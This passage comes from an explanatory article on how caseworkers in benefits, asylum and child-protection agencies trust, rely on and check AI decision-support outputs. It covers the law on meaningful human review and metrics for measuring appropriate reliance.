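# How far caseworkers trust AI decision-support tools, and what checking the output costs

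## Caseworkers, their AI tools and the duty to check

A caseworker handles individual cases for a public service. Some caseworkers decide the case. An asylum official grants or refuses refugee status, a benefits adjudicator allows or denies a claim, and a child-protection screener picks which reports about a child are investigated. Others only advise the client, for instance on which benefit to apply for. Since the 2010s, public agencies have given both groups decision-support tools, software that provides a score, summary, answer or draft but does not formally make the decision.

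A caseworker can act on an AI output as it stands or verify it first, which means checking it against the source material or by independent work. How much work this takes depends heavily on the kind of output. The law on human review requires a minimum level of checking but defines it only vaguely.

### Volume, deadlines and incomplete files

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how adjudicators in Colorado handle unemployment insurance claims. The claimant explains how their job ended. The adjudicator then decides whether the claimant earned enough in the relevant period and lost the job through no fault of their own. The former employer receives notice and may dispute the claimant's account. If the two accounts differ, the adjudicator sends written questions to one or both sides and waits for replies, which can take weeks.

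Case files contain little information at the start, and a claimant may mention the decisive fact only in passing. For example, a claimant might say that staffing at the workplace was unsafe, and the adjudicator has to find out whether that is a legal ground for quitting. The rules are also long; Colorado's labor and employment code has nearly 400,000 words. One adjudicator in California still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years.

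Adjudicators have many questions to decide, and they work under both time pressure and audit. Since January 2022, Colorado has recorded more than 3.3 million questions about how a job ended. Agencies track the share of claims they pay on time, which fell from 90% to 52% during the pandemic. Quality reviewers also audit a random sample of decisions each quarter.

Officials working under these conditions often make mistakes without AI. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 20 to 40% of decisions in the federal Department of Labor's workers' compensation system contain errors, and that 44% of food stamp denials are incorrect. So an AI tool should be compared with tired officials who have many cases waiting. But software can also repeat one mistake across thousands of cases. In 2013 Michigan's labor department deployed a model to identify fraudulent unemployment claims, and it led to false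 accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000.

A wrong refusal of asylum can send a person back to persecution. Maya Ellen Hertz, William Hamilton Byrne and Thomas Gammeltoft-Hansen, in Verfassungsblog's *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025), point out that outside evidence is scarce, so cases depend on the applicant's testimony and whether the official believes it. Outcomes also vary with who decides. They conclude that asylum has no ground truth, meaning no correct answer to score a decision against. An official can therefore check whether a summary matches the interview, but may have no way to know for certain whether the refusal was right.

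### Risk scores

A risk score is a number or a band that estimates how likely some event is in a given case: that a visa applicant will overstay, say, or that a child will enter foster care within two years. A statistical model produces it. Developers collect past cases with a recorded outcome, and a fitting procedure gives each recorded feature, such as the number of earlier reports about a family, a weight that makes the model's estimates match those outcomes as closely as possible. In one common form, logistic regression, the estimated probability for a new case is

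p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

where each x is a feature of the case and each b is a constant or weight learned from past cases. The agency may then cut p into bands such as low, medium and high. Other models replace the weighted sum with hundreds of small decision trees, but they too learn from the past cases on file.

A case can get a misleading score in several ways. A feature may be wrong because a clerk merged two people's records. The features may omit the decisive fact, such as that a violent partner moved out last week. Or the recorded outcome may be an earlier official's decision, in which case the model learns to predict what officials did. Hertz and her co-authors warn that models trained on historical decisions can reproduce old prejudice, and that a neutral-looking variable such as a postcode can stand in for race.

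Even without these faults, the score describes a group. If 30 of every 100 families with the same features go on to have a child removed, 0.3 is the right score for all 100, including the 70 in which no child is removed. A caseworker can't look up whether 0.3 is "true" of a particular family. To check the score, the caseworker has to compare the features with the file, ask which facts the model didn't have, and judge the case separately. If taken seriously, that last step is the assessment the caseworker would have made without the tool.

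### Summaries of files and interviews

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, generate the newer summaries. Developers set a model's billions of adjustable numbers by training it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and then training it further on examples and ratings of good answers. To summarise an asylum interview, the software gives the model the transcript and an instruction. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software selects one and adds it to the text. They repeat these steps until the summary is complete.

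That basic cycle has no step that compares a finished sentence with the transcript. Most sentences will be faithful, because the transcript strongly shapes the probabilities, but one with no basis in the transcript can be just as fluent. The technical literature calls this kind of invented fact a hallucination. Hertz and her co-authors add that developers have generally built these models to risk hallucinating rather than indicate uncertainty. A summary can also alter a fact, for instance by turning a brother into a cousin or dropping a "not", or leave out a relevant fact, which is called an omission.

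Newer models make fewer such mistakes on many tasks, but agencies do not always run the newest, so error rates from the best public systems are a poor guide to the tools caseworkers use. Colorado, for example, required claims data to stay inside its own secure computing environment, so Magesh and colleagues built their tool on open models that could run there and could not use stronger models hosted elsewhere.

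To check a summary, a caseworker traces each statement back to the passage it came from, then separately reads the source for anything the summary wrongly left out.

### Answers from policy documents

Caseworkers also use software that answers questions by searching rules, guidance or reports on conditions in an applicant's home country. It usually uses retrieval-augmented generation. The software splits the documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the caseworker's question in the same way and finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A language model then receives the question and these passages and writes an answer, often with links to the passages.

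Retrieval makes a language model less likely to invent an answer, because the model has the relevant text to work from, but it also introduces other errors. The search may fetch a passage on a similar but different rule, or a general rule without the exception that appears forty pages later. The collection may still hold guidance that the agency replaced last month, in which case the answer will accurately reflect an outdated source. The model can also misstate a passage that the search found correctly.

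When the tool's answer links to its sources, a caseworker can do a quick first check by opening the cited passage, reading it and looking at its date. This catches misstatements and, if the caseworker knows when the policy last changed, outdated guidance. It does not catch an exception the answer has left out. To notice that, the caseworker needs to know the policy already or read around the passage, but the staff who know the policy least have the most reason to ask the tool.

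### Transcripts and drafts

Software that transcribes interviews chooses words that fit both the sound and the words before them. It can therefore replace a place name or a word in an unfamiliar dialect with a plausible wrong word, which is harder to notice than gibberish. A caseworker can check a doubtful line by playing a few seconds of the recording, but has to listen to all of it to make sure that no sentence is missing.

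Drafting tools write text for the caseworker to edit, such as a decision letter, a case note or a set of questions. The Colorado system drafts questions. Before it existed, many adjudicators copied questions from their own spreadsheets and edited them. The system suggests follow-up topics based on the claim file, such as an accusation that the claimant fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picks from these topics or types an instruction, and a second language model drafts questions that the adjudicator can reword, delete or add to.

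A missing question does more damage than a poorly worded one, which is at least visible on the page. If the software doesn't suggest asking about unsafe staffing and the adjudicator doesn't think of it, the claimant's explanation never enters the file, and a later reviewer who reads every page will find nothing wrong. The only protection is for the adjudicator to read the original claim closely enough to see what still needs asking.

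### Why omissions cost more to find than inventions

Caseworkers can check an invented fact more easily than they can detect an omission. If a summary claims that the applicant left home in March 2023 and gives a page number, the caseworker can turn to that page. Without a page number, searching the source for the date will usually show whether the claim is supported. But when a summary leaves out a relevant fact, the caseworker has no statement to check, and the only dependable way to find the omission is to read the source.

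The time needed to trace a summary's statements therefore depends on how many there are, while the time needed to find omissions depends on the length of the source. Suppose, for illustration, that an interview transcript runs to 50 pages and its summary makes 12 factual statements. Tracing the statements at a minute each takes 12 minutes, and reading the transcript at two minutes a page takes 100. Software that links every statement to its passage might cut the tracing to four minutes, but it wouldn't shorten the reading. A shorter summary makes tracing faster still but leaves more room for omissions.

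Caseworkers have some partial shortcuts for checking the output. A caseworker who conducted the interview may remember facts missing from the output, but a colleague who takes over the file cannot. Keyword searches find facts that the caseworker already suspects are in the file.

Every summary leaves things out on purpose. Whether a missing detail counts as an omission depends on the legal question, which is broad in asylum cases. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* is a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group on two tools the UK Home Office uses in asylum cases, one for summarising interviews and one for searching country information. The lawyers start from the rule that a decision-maker must look at all material facts to determine whether the applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution. They argue that both tools may filter out crucial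 information because they write new text instead of organising the existing material as an index would. They add that the Home Office does not share the outputs with applicants, so the person best placed to notice a gap never sees the summary. The opinion comes from an advocacy group's lawyers and no court has endorsed it, but its argument on this point is hard to fault, because an official who must consider all the material facts cannot do so by reading a text that may lack some of them.

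### What the law requires of the human reviewer

European data protection law has long distinguished between decisions made with and without human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Read literally, the word "solely" seems to let an agency avoid the restriction by having an official click "approve" on every output.

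In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it. On this reasoning, Article 22 applies according to how far the outcome follows the score in practice. The case concerned private lending and two separate organisations, so applying it to a benefits office with its own risk model would extend the ruling, though only modestly. Its application to a summary is less certain, because a summary does not recommend an outcome.

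The United Kingdom has since rewritten its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework built on safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone judging that must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. People subject to a significant decision of this kind can obtain information about it, make representations, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The law firm Wiggin notes that strict limits remain where such a decision uses special category data. That category includes religion,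 political opinion and sexual orientation, which are often the grounds of an asylum claim.

The Act does not spell out what "meaningful" means. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, opened a consultation on draft guidance on 31 March 2026. The ICO said in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that it would withdraw the previous version only after finalising the new one. According to a commentary on the legal site Chambers, written for employers who recruit with AI, the regulator expects the person's involvement to be active and genuine, and the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change the outcome. An official who may overrule a score but never has time to open the file meets little of that test beyond the requirement for authority.

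The EU's AI Act comes at the question from the design of the tool. It classes certain uses as high-risk in a list called Annex III, which includes assessing eligibility for public benefits and assisting officials with asylum applications. Article 14 then sets the standard for human oversight. Its consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, obliges providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

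- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

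The high-risk rules do not yet bind these tools. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. A system already in use before then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, except that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, standards bodies had by then published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with Article 14, which is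 defining when oversight is effective.

Article 14 may not apply to some of the tools. The Act exempts Annex III systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply that exemption to asylum work. It can cover tools that transcribe or translate interviews, or write neutral summaries for the file, unless they assess credibility, link the applicant's statements to the legal framework or introduce elements that the applicant did not state. Individual risk scores are not exempt, because they profile people. It is unclear whether an occasional invented fact would count as an introduced element, since classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system. If a larger assistant steers the analysis of eligibility, the whole assistant is high-risk, including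 any summary function.

The draft guidelines are stricter about filing than about summarising. Software that sorts documents into folders qualifies only if it omits no items, but a neutral summary qualifies even though summaries leave things out. If the final guidelines keep this distinction, summaries will often carry no oversight duty under the AI Act, although they are the output in which omissions are hardest to find. Data protection law and the ordinary duties of a public decision-maker would still apply to the official who reads them.

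These rules don't specify how many minutes a review must take or how much of the file a reviewer must read. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which is unsurprising given such an open standard and such a long queue of cases. An official who signs after reading only the summary may not be adding any real check. Reading the whole transcript every time is clearly a review, but it takes up the hours that the agency bought the tool to save.

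## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Researchers separate what a person believes about a tool from what the person does with its output, because people can act the same way for different reasons. One official may sign a decision after reading only the AI summary because she believes the summary is accurate. Another may doubt it but sign anyway because twelve more files are due by Friday. The agency's records would look the same in both cases, but evidence about the tool's errors might change what the first official does, while the second mainly needs more time.

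### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and verification

Trust is a caseworker's belief about how far they can depend on a tool's output. Trustworthiness is how dependable the tool really is for a particular job. Reliance is the caseworker's behaviour in acting on an output or setting it aside. Verification means checking the output, and it can come before either choice. A caseworker who traces a summary's statements to the transcript and then uses the summary is still relying on it, but has better reason to.

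Definitions of trust vary. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work in this field draws on heavily, treats it as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, while *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, 2024) treats it as a belief about trustworthiness. The last definition has a practical advantage because a belief can be checked against the tool's record.

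Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, using a sequence from social psychology. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the tool can all affect whether trust leads to reliance, so someone may trust a tool and intend to use it but never find the time.

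People can also rely on a tool they distrust. A child-protection screener may think a risk score is little better than a guess, yet follow it because any departure needs a written justification. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Conversely, a benefits adjudicator may have found a policy search tool right every time for a year and still open each cited passage because office rules require it. Such rules rarely mention trust. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, studied the rules and guidance on AI in New York's courts and found that the documents that impose duties require verification but do not mention trust. Williams argues that this is because law regulates conduct rather than attitudes.

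Experiments confirm that trust and reliance are only loosely linked. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), so one measure accounted for about 18% of the variation in the other. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies and concluded that when reported trust falls, reliance does not always fall as far. This conclusion rests on limited evidence, because only one of the six studies deliberately exposed people to AI errors.

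*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an older experiment that found a more striking gap. In a flight simulation, 80 students tracked a target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, but gave the wrong instruction on six of 100 events. Participants knew that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right. Afterwards they estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, well below the true 94%, so as a group they trusted it too little. Yet they had followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Students in a simulator differ greatly from officials with a case file, but the result suggests that a staff survey about trust is a poor way to infer whether anyone checks the output.

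### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is one of three ways Lee and See describe the fit between trust and a tool. It is the match between how much a person trusts the tool and what the tool can do. If trust exceeds the tool's capability, the person overtrusts it, which can lead to misuse. If trust falls short, Lee and See call it distrust, which can lead to disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' benefits.

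Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in a tool's capability. Suppose transcription software gets 99% of words right in a quiet room and 70% when an interpreter joins by phone. A caseworker who guesses 92% and 88% knows which condition is worse, but the guesses differ by only four percentage points when the tool's accuracy differs by 29.

Specificity is whether a caseworker trusts the right parts of the tool at the right times. With high functional specificity, a caseworker has separate beliefs about each function, and may depend on an assistant to find a policy document but not to interpret it. With high temporal specificity, a caseworker's trust changes when the tool's capability changes, either over time or from one situation to another.

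People need information to form beliefs this precise. Lee and See sort it into performance (the tool's record), process (how it works and whether that suits the task) and purpose (what the designers built it for). A caseworker who knows that a search tool retrieves only a few passages for each question can predict that it will sometimes miss an exception, even if they have never seen it miss one. Trust based on only one of these kinds of information can be fragile.

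### Why trust can be right on average and fail on the wrong outputs

Calibration concerns beliefs about a tool or one of its functions, whereas a caseworker shows appropriate reliance on a single output by accepting it if it is right and rejecting it if it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance from earlier research that requires a person to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and to act on the difference.

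A calibrated caseworker may still be unable to tell which outputs are wrong. Suppose a tool gets 950 of 1,000 summaries right, and a caseworker correctly believes that it is right 95% of the time. If the caseworker accepts them all, 50 wrong summaries go into case files. Rejecting 5% at random, to match the tool's accuracy, hardly helps. On average, this would catch two or three of the wrong summaries and discard 47 or 48 right ones. The caseworker's belief is accurate, but it is the same for every summary, so it doesn't help identify the 50 wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall and the loss from failing to tell when the AI is the better guide.

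People are often much better at accepting correct outputs than at recovering from incorrect ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several ways of presenting AI predictions. Participants given explanations written by a language model agreed with 84.2% of correct predictions but recovered from only 16.2% of incorrect ones. Participants shown the predicted probability instead recovered from 37.5% of incorrect predictions but agreed with 75.8% of correct ones. Neither group came close to appropriate reliance, though both would look successful on overall accuracy if the tool were usually right.

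Better resolution and specificity narrow the gap, because a caseworker who knows which kinds of output tend to be wrong can check those more carefully. To close it completely, the caseworker would need evidence about the individual output, such as a visible contradiction, an accurate warning from the tool or a check against the source.

### How reliance fails

The literature has several names for failures of reliance, and writers often use them interchangeably. The examples in the table are illustrations.

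| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | The caseworker accepts a wrong output. | A summary dates an arrest to 2021 instead of 2012, and the official copies the date into the decision. |
| Underreliance | The caseworker rejects or ignores a right output. | The summary has the correct date, and the official disregards it. |
| Automation bias: error of commission | The caseworker follows a wrong output despite available evidence against it. | The official uses 2021 although the file contains an arrest warrant from 2012. |
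| Automation bias: error of omission | The caseworker misses something because the tool did not flag it. | Software that flags contradictions misses one, and so does the official, who has both statements. |
| Complacency | The caseworker monitors the tool too little, usually while busy with other work. | An official with a full interview list stops comparing outputs with the file. |
| Algorithm aversion | The caseworker discounts advice because an algorithm produced it. | An adjudicator ignores a suggestion that would have been welcome from a colleague. |
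| Selective adherence | The caseworker follows outputs that fit an existing belief, often a stereotype, and sets others aside. | A screener accepts high risk scores for families from one minority and questions them for everyone else. |

Overreliance and underreliance describe how a person responded to a single output, and anyone who knows the right answer can identify them. The other terms describe a tendency or a cause, which takes more evidence to establish. If an official carefully checks a summary against a transcript, but the transcript is wrong, accepting the resulting wrong summary is overreliance. It isn't automation bias, because no available information contradicted the summary.

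"Omission" has two meanings. In a summary, it is a relevant fact that the tool left out. In Skitka's sense, a person makes an error of omission by failing to notice a problem that the tool did not report. Williams uses "errors of omission" for faults in the AI-generated document itself, such as a missing precedent. The tool's omission often causes the person's error, but a caseworker can avoid that error by reading the source.

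Skitka's experiment measured how much a tool contributes to such errors. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18. The group with the aid still did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. A tool can therefore improve the overall result even though its users miss things they would have caught alone.

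Complacency overlaps with automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on both, found that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish the two by the kind of mistake the tool makes. Wrong advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice reveals complacency. By that distinction, many errors of omission come from complacency. A busy official who has stopped looking may need fewer simultaneous tasks, but one who sees the contrary evidence and still defers to the tool has a different problem.

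Algorithm aversion can cause underreliance, but so can a shortage of time or a misreading of the file. Setting an output aside is not always a sign of aversion, since the output may be wrong. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed public officials about algorithmic decision tools and sorted their accounts into ignoring the tool, deferring to it, and combining it with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing". Combining was the most common and deference was rare. However, these are self-reports, and officials who defer without noticing would be unlikely to mention it.

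Selective adherence can be invisible in the overall acceptance rate, because following too many high scores for one group may offset following too few for another.

### Hard cases for the definitions

Suppose a caseworker accepts every output from a tool that is right 95% of the time. By the standard that judges each output separately, five in every hundred acceptances are overreliance. Raees and Papangelis would call the whole pattern compliance, because the caseworker never distinguished right outputs from wrong ones. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes judging the strategy instead of the outcome, so reliance is appropriate if the person could expect the AI to outperform them. For example, if someone is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, that person can sensibly accept its advice when unsure, even if the advice turns out to be one of its rare errors.

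By that test, a caseworker who would be right 85% of the time alone and cannot check the tool's output should accept everything from the 95% tool. But caseworkers can usually open the file. When a quick check is possible, the tool's accuracy should be compared with how often they would be right after checking, which makes accepting everything harder to justify.

Grading by strategy also suits risk scores better than grading by outcome. *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of two identical loan applications that receive the same AI recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Grading by outcome would count following the advice as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. The same problem arises when a screener sees two families with the same features and the same score.

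A caseworker who rejects an accurate AI summary of an applicant's political activity because the applicant "doesn't look like an activist" is underrelying on the tool. If the summary had been wrong, rejecting it out of the same prejudice would have counted as appropriate reliance. The output-by-output standard measures only whether a choice matched the truth, so a caseworker can score well without using good judgment.

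The standard can also penalise careful work. A policy tool might state the correct benefit rate but cite a passage about another benefit. An adjudicator who checks the citation has good reason to reject the answer, but the standard counts the rejection as underreliance because the rate was correct. *In Search of Verifiability* describes such outputs as right for the wrong reason, and notes that to avoid wrongly rejecting one, a person must solve the problem from scratch, which saves no time. Relying on the AI only when it is right does not guarantee good decisions either. In the paper's hypothetical, an AI is right 10% of the time and two people can tell exactly when. One is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, so with the AI they reach 82% and 55%.

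A tool may also be reliable for one nationality or benefit and poor for another. Suppose it correctly summarises 98% of 900 interviews in a common language and 68% of 100 interviews in a rarer one. Overall, it gets 950 of 1,000 right, or 95%. A caseworker who trusts the tool at 95% is calibrated overall, but undertrusts it by 3 points for the common language and overtrusts it by 27 points for the rarer one, where 32 of the 50 errors are. An accurate published average could badly mislead someone who handles only the rarer language.

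Lee and See's functional specificity concerns the parts and modes of a machine, so applying it to groups of applicants extends the idea, but the logic is the same. It also distinguishes sensible caution from selective adherence. An official who checks every output in the rarer language because tests found more errors there is being sensibly cautious. An official who accepts the unfavourable outputs about those applicants and checks only the favourable ones is adhering selectively, because they are responding to the applicants rather than to the tool's accuracy.

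Finally, a supplier may replace the underlying model without telling anyone. Caseworkers who have learned the old model's usual errors can then become miscalibrated even though their trust hasn't changed. If the new model is worse, they will rely on it too much, and if it is better, they will reject and check its output needlessly. Temporal specificity would require their trust to change with the model, but they can't adjust to a change they don't know about. The only clue would be a run of unfamiliar errors, which caseworkers who have stopped checking won't see. The supplier and the agency are responsible for this kind of miscalibration, since they can announce the change and test the new version.

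### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

Fike and colleagues argue that designers of high-stakes systems should aim for calibrated trust rather than the most trust possible. Calibration is clearly the better aim, because an agency that judged a tool by how confident staff felt would count overtrust as a success.

But people need facts about a tool to calibrate their trust in it. Williams lists three: how often the tool fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the failure before it does harm. The New York documents call for such evidence on legal AI, report little of it, and rely instead on training, checklists and instructions to review. If an agency has never measured a tool's errors, a caseworker told to trust it "appropriately" has to guess how much trust that means.

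Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to calibration as a general goal even where evidence is plentiful. They argue that it assumes a known correct answer, a fixed benchmark, and a decision whose aims and options are already settled. Decision theorists call such problems "small worlds". In a "large world", people may not know all the possible outcomes or may still be working out what matters. An AI adviser can also change its user's goals, and with them the standard for judging its advice. Reducing such a decision to whether to trust the tool hides the work of defining its aims and options.

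Benk and Sokol acknowledge the counterargument that researchers may simply need to formalise calibration better. They reply that the formal frameworks work only once someone has settled the decision problem. They also say that trust remains relevant, and criticise only its use for problems it doesn't suit.

Casework contains both kinds of problem. Whether a summary gives the date in the transcript is a small-world question, so an official's trust in the summary can be well calibrated. Whether an applicant faces a real risk of persecution is not a small-world question, because asylum decisions have no ground truth to calibrate against. No one can therefore say what calibrated trust in a recommended refusal would be.

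A different objection would apply even to a tool known to be highly accurate. In decisions about rights, the official owes each person an independent judgment. Accuracy is measured across many cases, and 99 correct refusals do not justify a wrong one to the applicant who received it. The law also gives the power to decide to the official, who must weigh the material facts and be able to defend the result. Benk and Sokol describe following AI advice as a form of delegation, and calibration as a test of whether the tool is fit for it. The rights-based objection is that the official has no authority to delegate this judgment to anyone. Williams reports that New York's court advisory committee on AI takes this view of judges, who may delegate drafting but not judgment.

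Defenders of calibration can reply that no official works alone. Asylum officials depend on interpreters and country researchers, and do not redo their work. The official owes the applicant a judgment on the case but can still trust some of the material behind it. People also have an interest in getting the right result. If a tool is more accurate than a tired official, insisting on unaided judgment will cause some wrongful refusals. The legal profession already accepts a version of this argument. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, as Williams describes it, lets lawyers check less when earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

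The reply is convincing for tasks such as finding a policy passage or adding up a claimant's earnings, where redoing reliable work by hand would help nobody. It is weaker for the decision itself. The argument from accuracy needs a known right answer, which asylum decisions lack, so nobody can show that a tool makes them better than an official does. The comparison with lawyers is also imperfect. A judge and an opponent may catch a lawyer's mistake before it affects the outcome, but an official's decision takes effect unless the person affected manages to challenge it.

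Summaries are the difficult case because choosing what to leave out is part of judging what matters. An official may reach a conclusion independently, but only from the facts the software selected. Calibrated trust can help the official decide which statements to check and how closely, but the official still needs to read enough of the file to know what the applicant is claiming and why.

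## How appropriate reliance is measured

Measuring appropriate reliance requires knowing what the tool produced, what the caseworker did with it, and what the right answer was. Agencies usually have the tool's output on file, sometimes log the caseworker's response, and rarely know the right answer. Experimenters can arrange to know all three, but they combine them in different ways. Raees and Papangelis selected 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance. Of these, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 a rate of overreliance, and only eight a rate of underreliance. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers, so researchers have hardly tested these measures on professionals doing their own jobs.

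### Trust questionnaires

The easiest method is to ask people how much they trust the system. In 2000 Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a checklist of 12 statements about an automated system, seven expressing trust and five expressing distrust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) describes it as the most frequently used scale for trust in automation. Researchers often reverse the distrust scores and add them to the trust scores to get one number.

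A single trust score can hide a mixed opinion. Suppose answers run from 1 to 7, and an official who depends on a tool for dates but fears what it does to credibility evidence gives every statement a 6. Once the distrust statements are reverse-scored, her average is 4.3, close to that of a colleague who has no opinion and answers 4 throughout. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) had 1,485 people watch and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A single trust score fitted the answers poorly, while separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. An agency that uses the checklist should report both scores.

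The length of trust scales is another problem. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) found a 12-item scale valid and reliable for AI but often too long for settings that need frequent measurement, and tested a shorter form.

Even a good questionnaire is a poor measure of checking. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, self-reported reliance accounted for only about 7% of the variation in how often participants used the AI's explanations. Participants who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less.

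An agency can better measure calibration by asking caseworkers directly how many of the next 100 summaries will contain a material error, then comparing their estimates with an audit of those summaries. The gap between the estimates and the audit is in percentage points, as in Skitka's study of students using a flight aid.

### Agreement and override rates

The agreement rate is the share of outputs that a caseworker accepts, and the override rate is the share they reject. Software can easily log both. Neither measures whether the caseworker was right to accept or reject an output, so both can look good when the checking is poor.

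Take a tool that gives a caseworker 200 outputs, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Wrong outputs | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| All outputs | 185 | 15 | 200 |

The caseworker caught only six of the tool's 20 wrong outputs, a catch rate of 30%. Their reliance still looks well calibrated when measured by agreement rate, because they agreed with 185 of 200 outputs (92.5%) and the tool is right 90% of the time.

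If every correct output the caseworker rejects becomes an error, and they fix every error they catch, the final file is right in 171 + 6 = 177 cases, or 88.5%. This is lower than the tool's own 90% because the caseworker fixed six errors but added nine.

That assumption suits yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting "eligible" means deciding "not eligible". With a summary, a caseworker who doubts a correct date may check the transcript, find the same date and lose only time. If this happened all nine times, final accuracy would be 186 out of 200, or 93%. If a log records rejections but not what replaced them, evaluators can't tell whether a reviewer introduced errors or only took longer.

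Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculate how much an agreement rate leaves open for yes-or-no decisions. The caseworker in the example rejected 15 outputs. If all 15 had been right, final accuracy would be 82.5%, and if all 15 had been wrong, it would be 97.5%. A caseworker who rejected 7.5% of outputs at random would expect 84%. Their measure of reliance quality, Q, locates the actual result within the possible range:

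Q = (88.5 − 82.5) / (97.5 − 82.5) = 0.4

Q, the share of the tool's wrong recommendations that caseworkers reject, should be reported with the score they would get by rejecting recommendations at random. At an agreement rate of 90%, random rejection would score 0.1, so a Q of 0.4 shows some ability to pick out errors. At an agreement rate of 50%, random rejection would score 0.5, and the same Q would be worse than chance.

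The formulas also give a lower limit on acceptance rates that an agency can apply by auditing only the tool's accuracy. If the tool is 90% accurate, a caseworker who accepts fewer than 80% of its outputs can't beat it on yes-or-no decisions, however well they choose which ones to reject. They would reject more than 40 of the 200 outputs, and because only 20 are wrong, more than 20 of those rejections would be errors.

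Williams recommends reporting separately how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output (95% and 30% in the example). A combined score can rise even when people catch no more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

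### Switching and weight of advice

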